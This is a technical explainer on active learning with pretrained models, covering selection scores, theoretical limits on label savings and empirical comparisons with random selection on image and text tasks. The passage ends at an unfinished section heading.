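# Active learning with pretrained models: why choosing which examples to label often gains little over random selection

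## How active learning works and how pretrained models changed it

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model's own outputs or features determine which unlabelled examples people label next. Models that sort or transcribe usually learn from examples labelled with the correct answer, and labelling takes people's time. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that transcribing speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording lasts. If a model learns more from some examples than from others, a procedure that finds those examples should reach a given accuracy with fewer labels than random selection. Random selection draws examples uniformly from the same unlabelled pool and is the baseline for judging active learning methods.

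Settles gives a toy example in which active learning works very well. It has 400 points from two overlapping clouds, one for each class. A linear classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, compared with 90% when it was trained on 30 points chosen for lying close to its current boundary. Most of the random points lay far from the border between the classes, where the label was in little doubt.

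That classifier was trained from scratch. Most models now start from a pretrained one, which has already learned from a large body of text, images or sound. Active learning has had mixed results on these models compared with random selection.

### The loop

Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, set out the usual procedure:

1. People label a first set, in most experiments a random one.
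2. The model trains on it.
3. A selection score ranks every example left in the pool.
4. People label the batch that ranks highest.
5. The new labels join the old ones, the model trains again, and the loop repeats until accuracy is good enough or the money runs out.

Almost all published experiments simulate the human annotators. Researchers take a labeled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal each one when the method selects its example.

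Active learning with deep networks labels examples in batches because one more label hardly changes such a network, as Sener and Savarese (2017) point out in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, and retraining after every label would take far too long. The first rounds also suffer from the cold start problem, in which the model's uncertainty is barely informative because it has only a handful of labels. To address this, *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) proposes clustering the pool by its pretrained features and choosing even the first set from the clusters.

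### The selection scores

The three common forms of uncertainty sampling are scores computed only from $p(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model gives to label $y$ on example $x$. The model's most probable and second most probable labels for $x$ are written $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$.

Least confidence ranks examples by $1-p(\hat y_1\mid x)$, largest first, so the top examples are those whose most likely label has the lowest probability. Margin ranks them by $p(\hat y_1\mid x)-p(\hat y_2\mid x)$, smallest first, so the top examples are those whose two most likely labels are closest in probability. Entropy ranks them by $-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)$, largest first, so the top examples are those whose probability is spread most evenly over all the labels. With two classes, all three rankings are the same.

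BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. It needs several models that all fit the labels so far, sampled from the range of plausible parameter settings $\theta$:

$$\text{BALD}(x)=H[y\mid x,\mathcal D]-\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[H[y\mid x,\theta]\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $\mathcal D$ is the labelled data. The score is high when the average of the sampled models' predictions has high entropy but each model's prediction has low entropy, which can only happen if the models give high probability to different answers.

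Core-set selection, Sener and Savarese's method, ignores the predictions and looks at distances $\Delta$ between feature vectors. It seeks the batch $s^1$ that, together with the labelled set $s^0$, leaves no example far from a labelled one:

$$\min_{s^1}\ \max_i\ \min_{j\in s^0\cup s^1}\Delta(x_i,x_j)$$

Finding the best batch exactly is computationally hard. A greedy rule repeatedly picks the example farthest from all those already labelled or chosen. With this rule, the largest distance from any example to its nearest labelled or chosen one is at most twice the smallest possible.

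TypiClust, by Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, goes the other way and looks for the ordinary. It computes features without using labels, splits the data into as many clusters as there are labelled examples plus batch places, and takes the most typical example from each of the largest clusters that hold no label yet. Typicality is the inverse of the average distance to the $K$ nearest neighbours:

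$$\text{Typicality}(x)=\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_{x_i\in K\text{-NN}(x)}\lVert x-x_i\rVert\Big)^{-1}$$

BADGE combines uncertainty with diversity. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, treat the model's top label as if it were correct and compute the gradient that training on it would send to the last layer. For class $i$ this is

$$(g_x)_i=\big(p(i\mid x)-\mathbf 1[\hat y_1=i]\big)\,z(x)$$

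where $z(x)$ is the feature vector that enters the last layer. A confident prediction gives a short gradient. The batch then grows by random draws, each example's chance being proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest one already in the batch, so BADGE favours long gradients that point in different directions.

### Five messages

Suppose a helpline sorts messages into billing, delivery and fault. One labelled message is at (0, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space. Five unlabelled messages remain in the pool, and the budget covers labelling two of them. Messages A and B are near-duplicates, and no annotator could tell which category C belongs to.

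| Message | Billing | Delivery | Fault | Position | Least conf. | Margin | Entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "You billed me for a parcel that never came" | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 | (4, 0) | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| B: "You charged me for a parcel that never came" | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | (4.2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| C: "It has happened again" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | (0, 8) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.00 |
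| D: "The screen flickers when it rains" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 | (1.5, 6) | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| E: "The router will not switch on" | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | (0, 6) | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The BALD column assumes two sampled models whose probabilities average to those shown. On A, one model gives billing a probability of 0.90 and the other gives delivery 0.88. On C, both models make the same uncertain prediction.

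Least confidence selects C and A. Entropy selects C and D, because it also counts the probability the model assigns to D's two unlikely labels. Margin compares only the top two labels and selects A and B. BALD also selects A and B, but because the sampled models contradict each other on those messages. Core-set starts with C, the farthest point from the labelled message, and then takes B. TypiClust forms three clusters (the labelled message alone, A with B, and C with D and E) and, with $K=2$, selects A and E. BADGE draws at random, so its selection varies. If it draws A first, the chance of being drawn next is about 59% for C, 30% for D, 12% for E and one in 5,000 for B.

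Least confidence, entropy and core-set all waste a label on C, and BADGE probably does too. BALD avoids C but selects both A and B, which wastes a label because the two teach the model the same thing. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) describes this fault in BALD, which scores each example as if it were the only one in the batch, and replaces the sum of single scores with one score for the whole batch. Real pools can contain whole groups of messages like C, which researchers call collective outliers.

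TypiClust chooses E even though all the uncertainty scores rank it last. Hacohen and colleagues argue that a model with very few labels learns more from typical examples than from ones it is uncertain about, and that the reverse is true when it has many labels.

### Uncertainty that labels can remove

A and C differ in the type of uncertainty they contain. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more data would remove, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement in the labels and would remain even with more data. BALD's formula separates the two by splitting total entropy into the average entropy of the individual models (aleatoric) and their disagreement (epistemic). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls this split standard for active learning. Message A's total entropy of 0.81 is 0.41 aleatoric and 0.40 epistemic, while all of C's 1.09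 is aleatoric.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data can reduce, can contradict the usual measure of it. In Young's example, all the training data come from one region, where labels are coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes the labels in a second region. The usual measure counts all the uncertainty about the second region as epistemic, yet no amount of further data from the first region reduces it, while a single label from the second removes it. Whether uncertainty can be removed therefore depends on what data can be collected, which in active learning means on what the pool contains.

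Young also found a problem with how real systems estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. In one of the two training regimes Young examined, the disagreement shrinks to zero while real epistemic uncertainty remains. In the other, the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting weights, and a training parameter sets its scale. A BALD score computed from such networks may therefore be a poor measure of how much a model would learn from a label.

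Uncertainty scores also depend on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 0.9 to a set of messages, nine in ten of them have the predicted label. Poor calibration harms selection when the model is overconfident on some kinds of examples but not others. If a two-class model overstates its confidence by the same rule on every example, the examples stay in the same order and the batch doesn't change. Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* that the networks in most earlier studies, which were retrained each round from random weights or a modest pretrained base, were often badly calibrated.

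### Where labels meet a pretrained model

The approach that needs the least computation leaves the pretrained model unchanged. The model converts each input into a feature vector once, and the labels are used only to train a small classifier on these frozen features. Gupte and colleagues do this with DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, and a linear classifier. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, use a Bayesian version of logistic regression on frozen features of text and images. Retraining is fast, distances between examples stay the same from round to round, and the classifier is small enough to make sampling the models that BALD needs practical.

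Fine-tuning goes further by using the new labels to update the pretrained model's own weights, or a small set of added weights. The features change whenever the model trains, so a distance measured in one round may not hold in the next. The labeled set is also small relative to the model. Margatina and Aletras describe language models with millions or billions of parameters learning from a few hundred examples. Some of these training runs fail, and a failed model's uncertainty is noise, so using it to choose examples amounts to random selection with extra computation.

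In preference training, the method behind much of the alignment of chat models, the item to label is a prompt $x$ with two responses, and the label says which response is better. The Bradley-Terry model links such judgements to a hidden reward $r$:

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. One route fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate model. It writes the reward in terms of the language model itself, as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to that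 copy. With $a$ the preferred response, the loss for one label is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\right)$$

It falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected response towards the preferred one, relative to the reference copy.

Selection scores also work for preferences. Houlsby and colleagues, who used the normal curve in place of $\sigma$, showed that a preference between two items is a two-class problem on the difference of their rewards, so BALD applies without changes. But a predicted probability near 0.5 can mean either that the rewards are still poorly known, in which case a label would help, or that the two responses are about equally good, in which case the label is close to random. The pool is also different, because in online training the model generates the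 candidate responses, so the pool changes as the model does. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a selection rule for this setting that first selects for uncertainty in the language model and then filters the pairs by the difference in their rewards.

### Three measures of the same advantage

The simplest way to report an advantage over random selection is the gap in accuracy at a fixed labeling budget. In one of Settles's examples, a classifier separating baseball from hockey messages reached an accuracy of 0.810 after 30 labels chosen by uncertainty and 0.730 after 30 random ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. A single budget can mislead, because two learning curves that meet at the end may have been far apart earlier. The area under the learning curve averages performance over all the budgets tested, but a large early lead can hide the lack of a late one. Margatina and Aletras found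 that most studies plot the whole curve, while some only give a table of results from the last round.

Label saving is the number of labels needed to reach a given performance with randomly chosen examples, divided by the number needed with selected examples. A value of 1 means no saving, and 2 means that selection needs half as many labels. This is the natural measure for anyone who pays for labels.

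The measures can lead to opposite conclusions on the same data. In *On the Marginal Benefit of Active Learning*, Chan, Li and Oymak (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, both from random weights and after pretraining on the photographs without their labels. One of their selection methods, VAAL, trains a second network to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones and selects the unlabelled images that look least like the labelled set. The accuracies are percentages from the paper. The label savings are estimated here by drawing a straight line between the accuracies of random selection at 150 and 250 labels.

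| Start | Random, 150 labels | VAAL, 150 labels | Random, 250 labels | Gap at 150 | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 32.89 | 35.48 | 40.85 | 2.59 points | about 1.22 |
| Pretrained | 74.80 | 75.82 | 76.73 | 1.02 points | about 1.35 |

Pretraining cut VAAL's accuracy lead over random selection from 2.59 points to 1.02, but raised the number of labels it saved from about 32 to about 53. As a share of the remaining errors, the lead hardly changed, at about 4% with and without pretraining. The label saving grew because adding random labels improved accuracy more slowly after pretraining. Another 100 random labels added 8 points when training started from random weights, but less than 2 points after pretraining, so random selection needed more labels to close a smaller gap. The flatter curve also makes the label saving less reliable, since an error of half a point in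 either method's accuracy would change it considerably, and these figures come from few runs.

### Do the savings add up?

Pretraining greatly reduces the number of labels a model needs. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained network reached 65.63% with labels for 40 randomly chosen examples, while the network that started from random weights reached only 40.85% with 250. Pretraining therefore cut the labels needed by a factor of more than six, without any active learning. If active learning saved labels independently of pretraining, the two factors would multiply, and a modest factor of 1.3 from active learning would raise the combined factor from six to nearly eight.

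Pretraining could reduce active learning's gain over random selection, because it already extracts much of the structure of the pool, such as which examples resemble each other, and methods that spread labels over the pool use that same structure. It could also increase the gain, because distances and uncertainties computed from good features should guide selection better than those from a network trained on 40 images.

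Early evidence on images suggested that pretraining and selection provide much of the same benefit. Chan and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of selection disappears when the model also trains on the unlabelled images. *Reducing Label Effort* (2021) reported that selection added nothing to self-supervised pretraining at low budgets and helped only when labels were plentiful. But when Gupte and colleagues used frozen DINOv2 features on a 100-class set of photographs, 400 labels chosen by TypiClust gave 86.8% accuracy, while 800 random labels gave 86.0%. Selection also helped pretrained models that predict the energies of atoms and the forces between them. In *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026), pretraining alone cut the energy error under random selection from 14.17 to 6.33 millielectronvolts, and selecting with the pretrained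 model's features reduced it to 2.83.

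## What theory says about when choosing labels can help

Active learning saves the most labels when there is only one number to learn. Suppose every example is a point between 0 and 1, with one class below an unknown threshold and the other above it. Suppose also that the pool covers this interval densely and evenly, and that every label is correct. A classifier's error is then the distance between its threshold and the true one.

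With $n$ random labels, the nearest labelled point on each side of the threshold is about $1/n$ away on average, so an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ random labels. Active learning can use binary search, which labels the middle point of the interval, keeps the half that contains the threshold, and repeats. Each label halves the interval, so this takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. When $\varepsilon=0.01$, random selection needs about 100 labels, while binary search needs 7 to narrow the interval to 1/128, which reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 14. When $\varepsilon=0.0001$, random selection needs about 10,000 labels and binary search needs about 14, a reduction by a factor of more than 700.

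*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the same $1/\varepsilon$ figure for the number of labels needed under random selection, and lists positive results for other kinds of classifier. But reductions this large need special conditions. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) name two known cases in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*: thresholds on a line, and linear boundaries through data spread evenly over a sphere.

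### What noise takes away

Binary search fails if labels can be wrong, because one wrong label discards the half that contains the threshold. Let $\nu$ be the error of the best classifier that the chosen type of model can express. It includes both noise in the labels and patterns the model cannot represent. Let $\varepsilon$ now be how far above $\nu$ the trained classifier's error may lie. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proved that in the worst case every active learning method needs at least on the order of

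$$\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

labels, plus a term that does not depend on $\nu$. Here $d$ measures how flexible the type of classifier is (1 for a threshold), and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure.

A simple case shows where the $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ comes from. Suppose all the errors fall in one region that holds a share $2\nu$ of the pool, where the labels are almost coin flips. Two candidate classifiers give opposite answers there. If their overall errors differ by $\varepsilon$, the labels in that region favour one over the other by only $\varepsilon/(2\nu)$. Detecting a bias of size $b$ in a coin takes on the order of $1/b^2$ flips, so telling the classifiers apart takes on the order of $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels from the region. Random selection needs as many labels from the region, but only a share $2\nu$ of its labels land there, so it needs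 on the order of $\nu/\varepsilon^2$ in total. Active learning saves labels by skipping the rest of the pool, but the labels it collects inside the region are just as noisy.

Ignoring constants, the noise term at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is 0.01 for a clean task with $\nu=0.001$ and 400 for a noisy one with $\nu=0.2$. The number of labels needed for the clean task can therefore still be close to that of binary search. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, binary search needs only three more labels and the clean task's noise term is still only 1, but the noisy task's rises to 40,000. Random selection on the noisy task needs about 2,000 labels at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 200,000 at $\varepsilon=0.001$. Active learning keeps an advantage of about $1/\nu$, or fivefold, but that advantage no longer grows as the target gets stricter.

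Beygelzimer and colleagues show a similar limit when examples arrive one at a time and the method decides whether to request each label. For $T$ examples, any method needs a number of labels at least proportional to $\nu T$.

Hanneke (2025) proved the matching positive result in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*. For every class of classifiers, the best possible active method needs fewer labels than random selection, by a factor proportional to $\nu$ in the leading term of the label count. Earlier guarantees contained an extra factor that could cancel this gain. The result shows what is possible in principle with an algorithm designed to achieve the bound, but Hu and Mussmann note that practitioners generally do not use algorithms from this branch of theory.

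The usual selection scores have no such guarantee. The examples they choose are a biased sample of the pool, and Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that some early methods might never find the best classifier, even with unlimited labels. They correct for this bias by selecting each example with a known probability $p$ and weighting it by $1/p$ in training, so an example with a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times. With suitable probabilities, this method never needs many more labels than random selection, but ordinary uncertainty sampling doesn't use such weights.

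### Label saving and final error

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, found a similar inverse relationship for a method people do use, uncertainty sampling with logistic regression. In logistic regression, a label's information about the boundary is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. That is 0.25 for an example at 50% and about 0.01 for one at 99%, so the uncertain example is worth about 25 confident ones. Uncertainty sampling collects labels worth 0.25 each, while random selection collects the pool's average:

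$$\text{label saving}\approx\frac{1/4}{\mathbb E[\sigma(1-\sigma)]}$$

If the model is calibrated, the average in the denominator lies between half the final error and the whole of it. Writing $\text{Err}$ for the error the classifier would reach with unlimited labels gives

$$\frac{1}{4\,\text{Err}}<\text{label saving}<\frac{1}{2\,\text{Err}}$$

The saving is near the upper end when the model is nearly certain about most of the pool and close to guessing on a few examples, and near the lower end when its errors are spread thinly over many fairly confident predictions.

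| Final error | Predicted label saving |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.5 to 5 |
| 5% | 5 to 10 |
| 1% | 25 to 50 |

Mussmann and Liang tested the relationship between label saving and the inverse of the final error on 21 two-class datasets, starting with 100 random labels and using a budget of 1,000. The correlation was 0.79 after they capped three extreme values. On every dataset where the error was below 10%, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random selection. They suggest labelling at random until the test error falls below about 10% and then switching to uncertainty sampling.

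The formula ranks tasks better than it predicts the size of the saving. Mussmann and Liang cite earlier results for deep networks on three image datasets, where labels were saved by factors of about 6 at 1% error, 2 at 10% and 1 at 35%. The formula ranks these datasets correctly, but it predicts a factor of at least 25 at 1% error.

### Do better features bring the predicted saving?

Taken alone, this result suggests that pretraining should help active learning. If better features cut the final error from 20% to 5%, the predicted saving rises from a factor of between 1.25 and 2.5 to a factor of between 5 and 10. But the saving is limited because pretraining can remove errors caused by poor features, not those caused by noisy labels. If 30% of labels would contradict even the best possible prediction, the predicted saving stays below a factor of 1.7 however good the features are. It is therefore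 worth measuring annotator noise before adopting a selection method.

Hu and Mussmann's experiments allow a rough test. The experiments compared random selection with least-confidence selection on six text and image datasets with frozen pretrained features, and on five tabular datasets. Both methods started from 100 randomly chosen labeled examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for all six pretrained datasets and three of the tabular ones.

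| Dataset | Random, 300 labels | Least confidence, 200 labels | Least confidence, 300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW (satellite images) | 90.0 | 91.8 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 88.4 | 87.3 | 96.5 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 82.3 | 83.6 | 90.2 |
| Civil Comments (text) | 84.8 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| AG News (text) | 83.9 | 83.8 | 87.9 |
| Yelp (text) | 77.6 | 77.3 | 80.1 |
| Credit card fraud (table) | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
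| Satellite (table) | 82.4 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Vowels (table) | 43.6 | 42.5 | 43.3 |

The gains mostly follow the predicted order. They are largest on the two image sets where the error falls below 4%, small on Yelp, where it stays near 20%, and absent on Vowels, where more than half the predictions are wrong. On all six pretrained datasets, least confidence with 200 labels came within two points of random selection with 300, so it reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly 1.5. The first 100 labels were random in both cases, so 100 chosen labels helped about as much as 200 random ones. The saving at 99% accuracy on fMoW could be much larger, but measuring it would require running random selection for far longer.

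Credit card fraud is an exception. Its error of about 7% predicts a saving of at least 3.5, but active selection gained nothing. Random selection also improved by only 0.4 points between 200 and 300 labels, so the classifier may already have been close to its limit. The six successes don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because Hu and Mussmann turned each text and image task into one class against all the rest. This made the positive class rare, and they note that data selection matters more when classes are imbalanced.

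Several of Mussmann and Liang's assumptions often fail in practice:

- The proof lets the number of labels grow without limit, and the result holds only for errors close to the final one. Many projects stop after a few hundred labels.
- The random starting set must be large enough to place the boundary roughly correctly, which rules out a cold start.
- The pool must be far larger than the budget and must contain examples right at the boundary. Good pretrained features can push the classes so far apart that few examples remain there.
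- Near the boundary, the labels must behave as the model expects. Collective outliers violate this.
- The features must stay fixed, which excludes fine-tuning.

### Wide features and few labels

The theory also keeps the number of features fixed as the number of labels grows, and all 21 of Mussmann and Liang's datasets had fewer than 100 features. Pretrained feature vectors are much longer. Those that Hu and Mussmann used had 384 to 768 features before compression and 168 to 348 after.

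Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, proved that random selection can beat margin sampling when there are far more features than labels, even if every label is correct and margin sampling uses the true boundary to choose examples. In their setting, one feature determines the class and the others are independent noise. The two classes are equally common, many examples lie near the boundary, the pool is much larger than the labelling budget, and only a small share of the labels come from a random starting set. The classifier is a logistic regression that separates the labelled examples by the widest possible margin.

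With so many features, chance patterns in the noise are enough to separate the labelled examples. The informative feature takes large values in examples far from the boundary, so a classifier trained on them gives it substantial weight. The feature is nearly zero in examples close to the boundary, so a classifier trained on those relies mostly on the noise features to separate them. That classifier fits every chosen label but predicts new examples badly.

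A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a classifier is trained on 100 labeled examples with 1,000 features each, and its weights are the average of those examples after the sign of every example in one class is flipped. The 999 noise features contribute a vector of length about $\sqrt{999/100}\approx3.2$ in an arbitrary direction. If random examples lie 1.3 from the boundary on average, they contribute 1.3 in the right direction, and the classifier gets about 31% of new examples wrong. Examples chosen at a distance of 0.1 contribute only 0.1, and the error rises to about 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

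Țifrea and colleagues then tested 15 real datasets with more than 100 features. They balanced the classes and removed the examples that a linear classifier got wrong, which should have favoured margin sampling. On most datasets, random selection was still more likely to beat margin sampling across a broad range of small budgets. Margin sampling did even worse when it used the true boundary to select examples, so a poor early model cannot be the whole explanation. Removing the quarter or half of the pool nearest the true boundary helped considerably, but nobody knows the true boundary in practice, and excluding examples near the estimated one did not help.

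The number of features does not by itself determine whether choosing labels helps, even in a case that resembles the theorem, such as 50 labels with 768 features per example. Hu and Mussmann used 342 features per example on fMoW and started from 20 labels instead of 100. After 220 labels, least confidence still reached 94.7%, compared with 85.5% for random selection. This is probably in part because the number of labels was fairly close to the number of features. Another probable reason is that good pretrained features spread information about the class over many directions, whereas in the theorem it lies in a single direction. The risk should be greatest when there are many features, they separate the required classes poorly, and the label budget is well below their number.

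### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

Hacohen and colleagues give a different reason why uncertainty sampling can fail with few labels. Their model divides the pool into an easy region, with a share $p$ of the examples, and a hard region with the rest. Separate learners handle the two regions. If $E(m)$ is the error after $m$ labels in the easy region, the hard region has error $E(\alpha m)$, where a small $\alpha$ means that labels there reduce the error slowly. With $m_1$ easy and $m_2$ hard labels, the total error is

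$$p\,E(m_1)+(1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2)$$

The next label is best spent in the region where it reduces this total more. In their example, $E(m)=e^{-m}$, $p=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.1$. After a random sample of $m$ labels, an extra easy label reduces the error at a rate of $0.8e^{-0.8m}$ and an extra hard one at a rate of $0.02e^{-0.02m}$. At $m=2$, the easy label reduces the error about eight times as much as the hard one. The two rates are equal at $m=\ln 40/0.78\approx4.7$. At $m=10$, the hard label reduces the error about 60 times as much as the easy one, because the error in the easy region is already close to zero.

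The switch comes so early because this learner is unrealistically fast. With $E(m)=e^{-m/100}$, the switch comes at about 470 labels. If pretraining then made learning six times faster in both regions, it would come at about 80, so a budget that is small for a model trained from scratch may be large for a pretrained one.

The general proof requires the error to fall to zero faster than any power of the number of labels, a condition that noisy tasks and many real learning curves do not meet. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the slower curve $E(m)=(1+m)^{-1/2}$ also produces a switch in the same test, at about 19 labels.

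Weak uncertainty estimates could also explain the failure at small budgets, so Hacohen and colleagues tested that. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose examples for new networks that started with 10 labels. Choosing the examples with the smallest margins did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. This result and Țifrea and colleagues' experiment with the true boundary both suggest that better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix selection at very small budgets.

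*How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reversed TypiClust to choose the least typical examples. At large budgets, this beat random selection, as the model predicts, though other high-budget methods did better still. The experiments that vary the budget directly can test whether the same switch appears on frozen image features.

### Why the same saving buys fewer points

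Even if pretraining leaves the label saving unchanged, selection's lead in accuracy over random labeling can almost disappear. The following invented curves illustrate this. Each gives the error in percent after $n$ random labels, and selection always has a label saving of two, so 1,000 chosen labels give the same error as 2,000 random ones.

| Illustrative learning curve | Error, 1,000 random labels | Error, 1,000 chosen labels | Lead |
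|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining: $200\,n^{-1/3}$ | 20.0% | 15.9% | 4.1 points |
| Lower error, same exponent: $50\,n^{-1/3}$ | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.0 point |
| Lower error, flatter curve: $10\,n^{-0.1}$ | 5.0% | 4.7% | 0.3 points |

If error falls as $a\,n^{-b}$ with the number of random labels $n$, a method that needs half as many labels as random selection removes a share $1-2^{-b}$ of the error at the same number of labels, which is 21% when $b=1/3$ but only 7% when $b=0.1$. Pretraining can therefore shrink the method's advantage in two ways, by leaving less error to remove and by flattening the curve. In all three rows, random selection would need another 1,000 labels to match the chosen ones. An experiment whose results vary by half a point between runs would easily detect the advantage in the first row and probably miss it in the last.

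On a flatter curve, each point of lead also corresponds to a larger label saving, as with VAAL after pretraining. At 1,000 labels, a one-point lead corresponds to a saving of about 1.2 times on the first curve and about 9 times on the last. If pretraining also increased the label saving, as Mussmann and Liang's formula predicts, the lead would recover only partly. On the last curve, an eightfold saving would give a lead of only 0.9 points.

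## Comparisons with random selection on text

Comparisons on text mostly use classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic or reviews by sentiment. Active learning usually beats random selection by at most one or two percentage points of accuracy. The gain varies a lot between tasks, and how the model is trained often matters more than how the examples are chosen.

### Uneven gains before BERT

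*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested entropy sampling on film reviews, product reviews, questions sorted by topic, and statements sorted into subjective and objective. It used three classifiers: a linear support vector machine (SVM) on word counts and two small neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. The networks started from pretrained vectors for single words, but none of the classifiers was a pretrained language model. Each experiment began with labels for a random 2.5% of the pool, and the results are averages over ten runs.

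Their results include 24 cases in which the same model chose the examples and then learned from them, with 10% or 20% of the pool labelled. Active learning beat random selection in 17 cases, tied in one and did worse in six. The differences ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.8, with an average gain of about 0.3. On the question dataset, active learning with the CNN was 1.9 points behind random selection when 10% of the pool was labelled and 1.2 points ahead at 20%.

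Gains were steadier in named entity recognition, where a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Two models on two datasets gained between 0.3 and 1.7 points of F1, a score that falls when a model marks the wrong words or misses a name.

A practitioner can't easily tell beforehand which of these cases applies. Lowell and colleagues point out that checking whether a method beats random selection on a new task requires labeling a random sample of examples, and active learning is meant to avoid that expense.

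### Labels that outlive the model

Labelled datasets often stay in use longer than the model used to choose their examples. Lowell and colleagues therefore also trained each classifier on examples chosen using a different classifier. The second classifier (the "successor") did better than with random examples in 20 of 48 cases, the same in one and worse in 27, with an average loss of about 0.3 points. The LSTM did worse in 14 of its 16 cases. On product reviews with 20% of the pool labelled, the CNN reached 74.1% with random examples but 71.5% with examples chosen using the LSTM.

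Training a successor model on examples that another model selected can work less well than training it on randomly selected ones. A likely reason is that uncertainty sampling collects examples near the first model's decision boundary, and the successor's boundary lies somewhere else. In named entity recognition, however, successors trained on the selected examples matched or beat those trained on random examples in all eight cases.

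### Fine-tuned BERT

BERT is a language model that Google pretrained to fill in missing words in sentences. In *Revisiting Uncertainty-based Query Strategies for Active Learning with Transformers*, Schröder, Niekler and Potthast (2021) fine-tuned BERT on the four classification datasets that Lowell and colleagues used and on AG's News, a set of news articles in four topics. They also fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a smaller pretrained model, and trained an SVM and a CNN for comparison. Each model started with 25 labels and received 25 more in each of 20 rounds, for a total of 525. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over the five datasets and five runs.

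| Model | Random | Margin | Lead | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 75.7 | 76.7 | 1.0 | 4% |
| CNN | 80.4 | 81.8 | 1.4 | 7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 88.4 | 90.2 | 1.8 | 16% |
| BERT | 89.9 | 91.4 | 1.5 | 15% |

With both pretrained models, random selection performed worst of the five methods on every dataset. The lead over random selection was no smaller than with the older models, and as a share of the remaining errors it was two to four times as large. This is consistent with Mussmann and Liang's result that active learning saves more labels when the final error is low.

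Random selection did well in the first rounds, and most of the lead over it came later. Over the whole learning curve, margin sampling with BERT was 1.2 points ahead of random selection, while entropy was 0.2 points behind it.

Four of those five datasets have classes of about equal size. In *Active Learning for BERT*, Ein-Dor, Halfon and colleagues (2020) studied two-class tasks with very small labeling budgets, often with one rare class. Selection improved BERT, especially when the starting labels came from a keyword search, as they do in many real projects. If one message in a hundred contains a threat, 100 random labels will include about one threat, so people search for threatening words instead. The search gives them a biased sample of the rare class, and selection can then help find examples that the keywords missed.

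### Training makes more difference than selection

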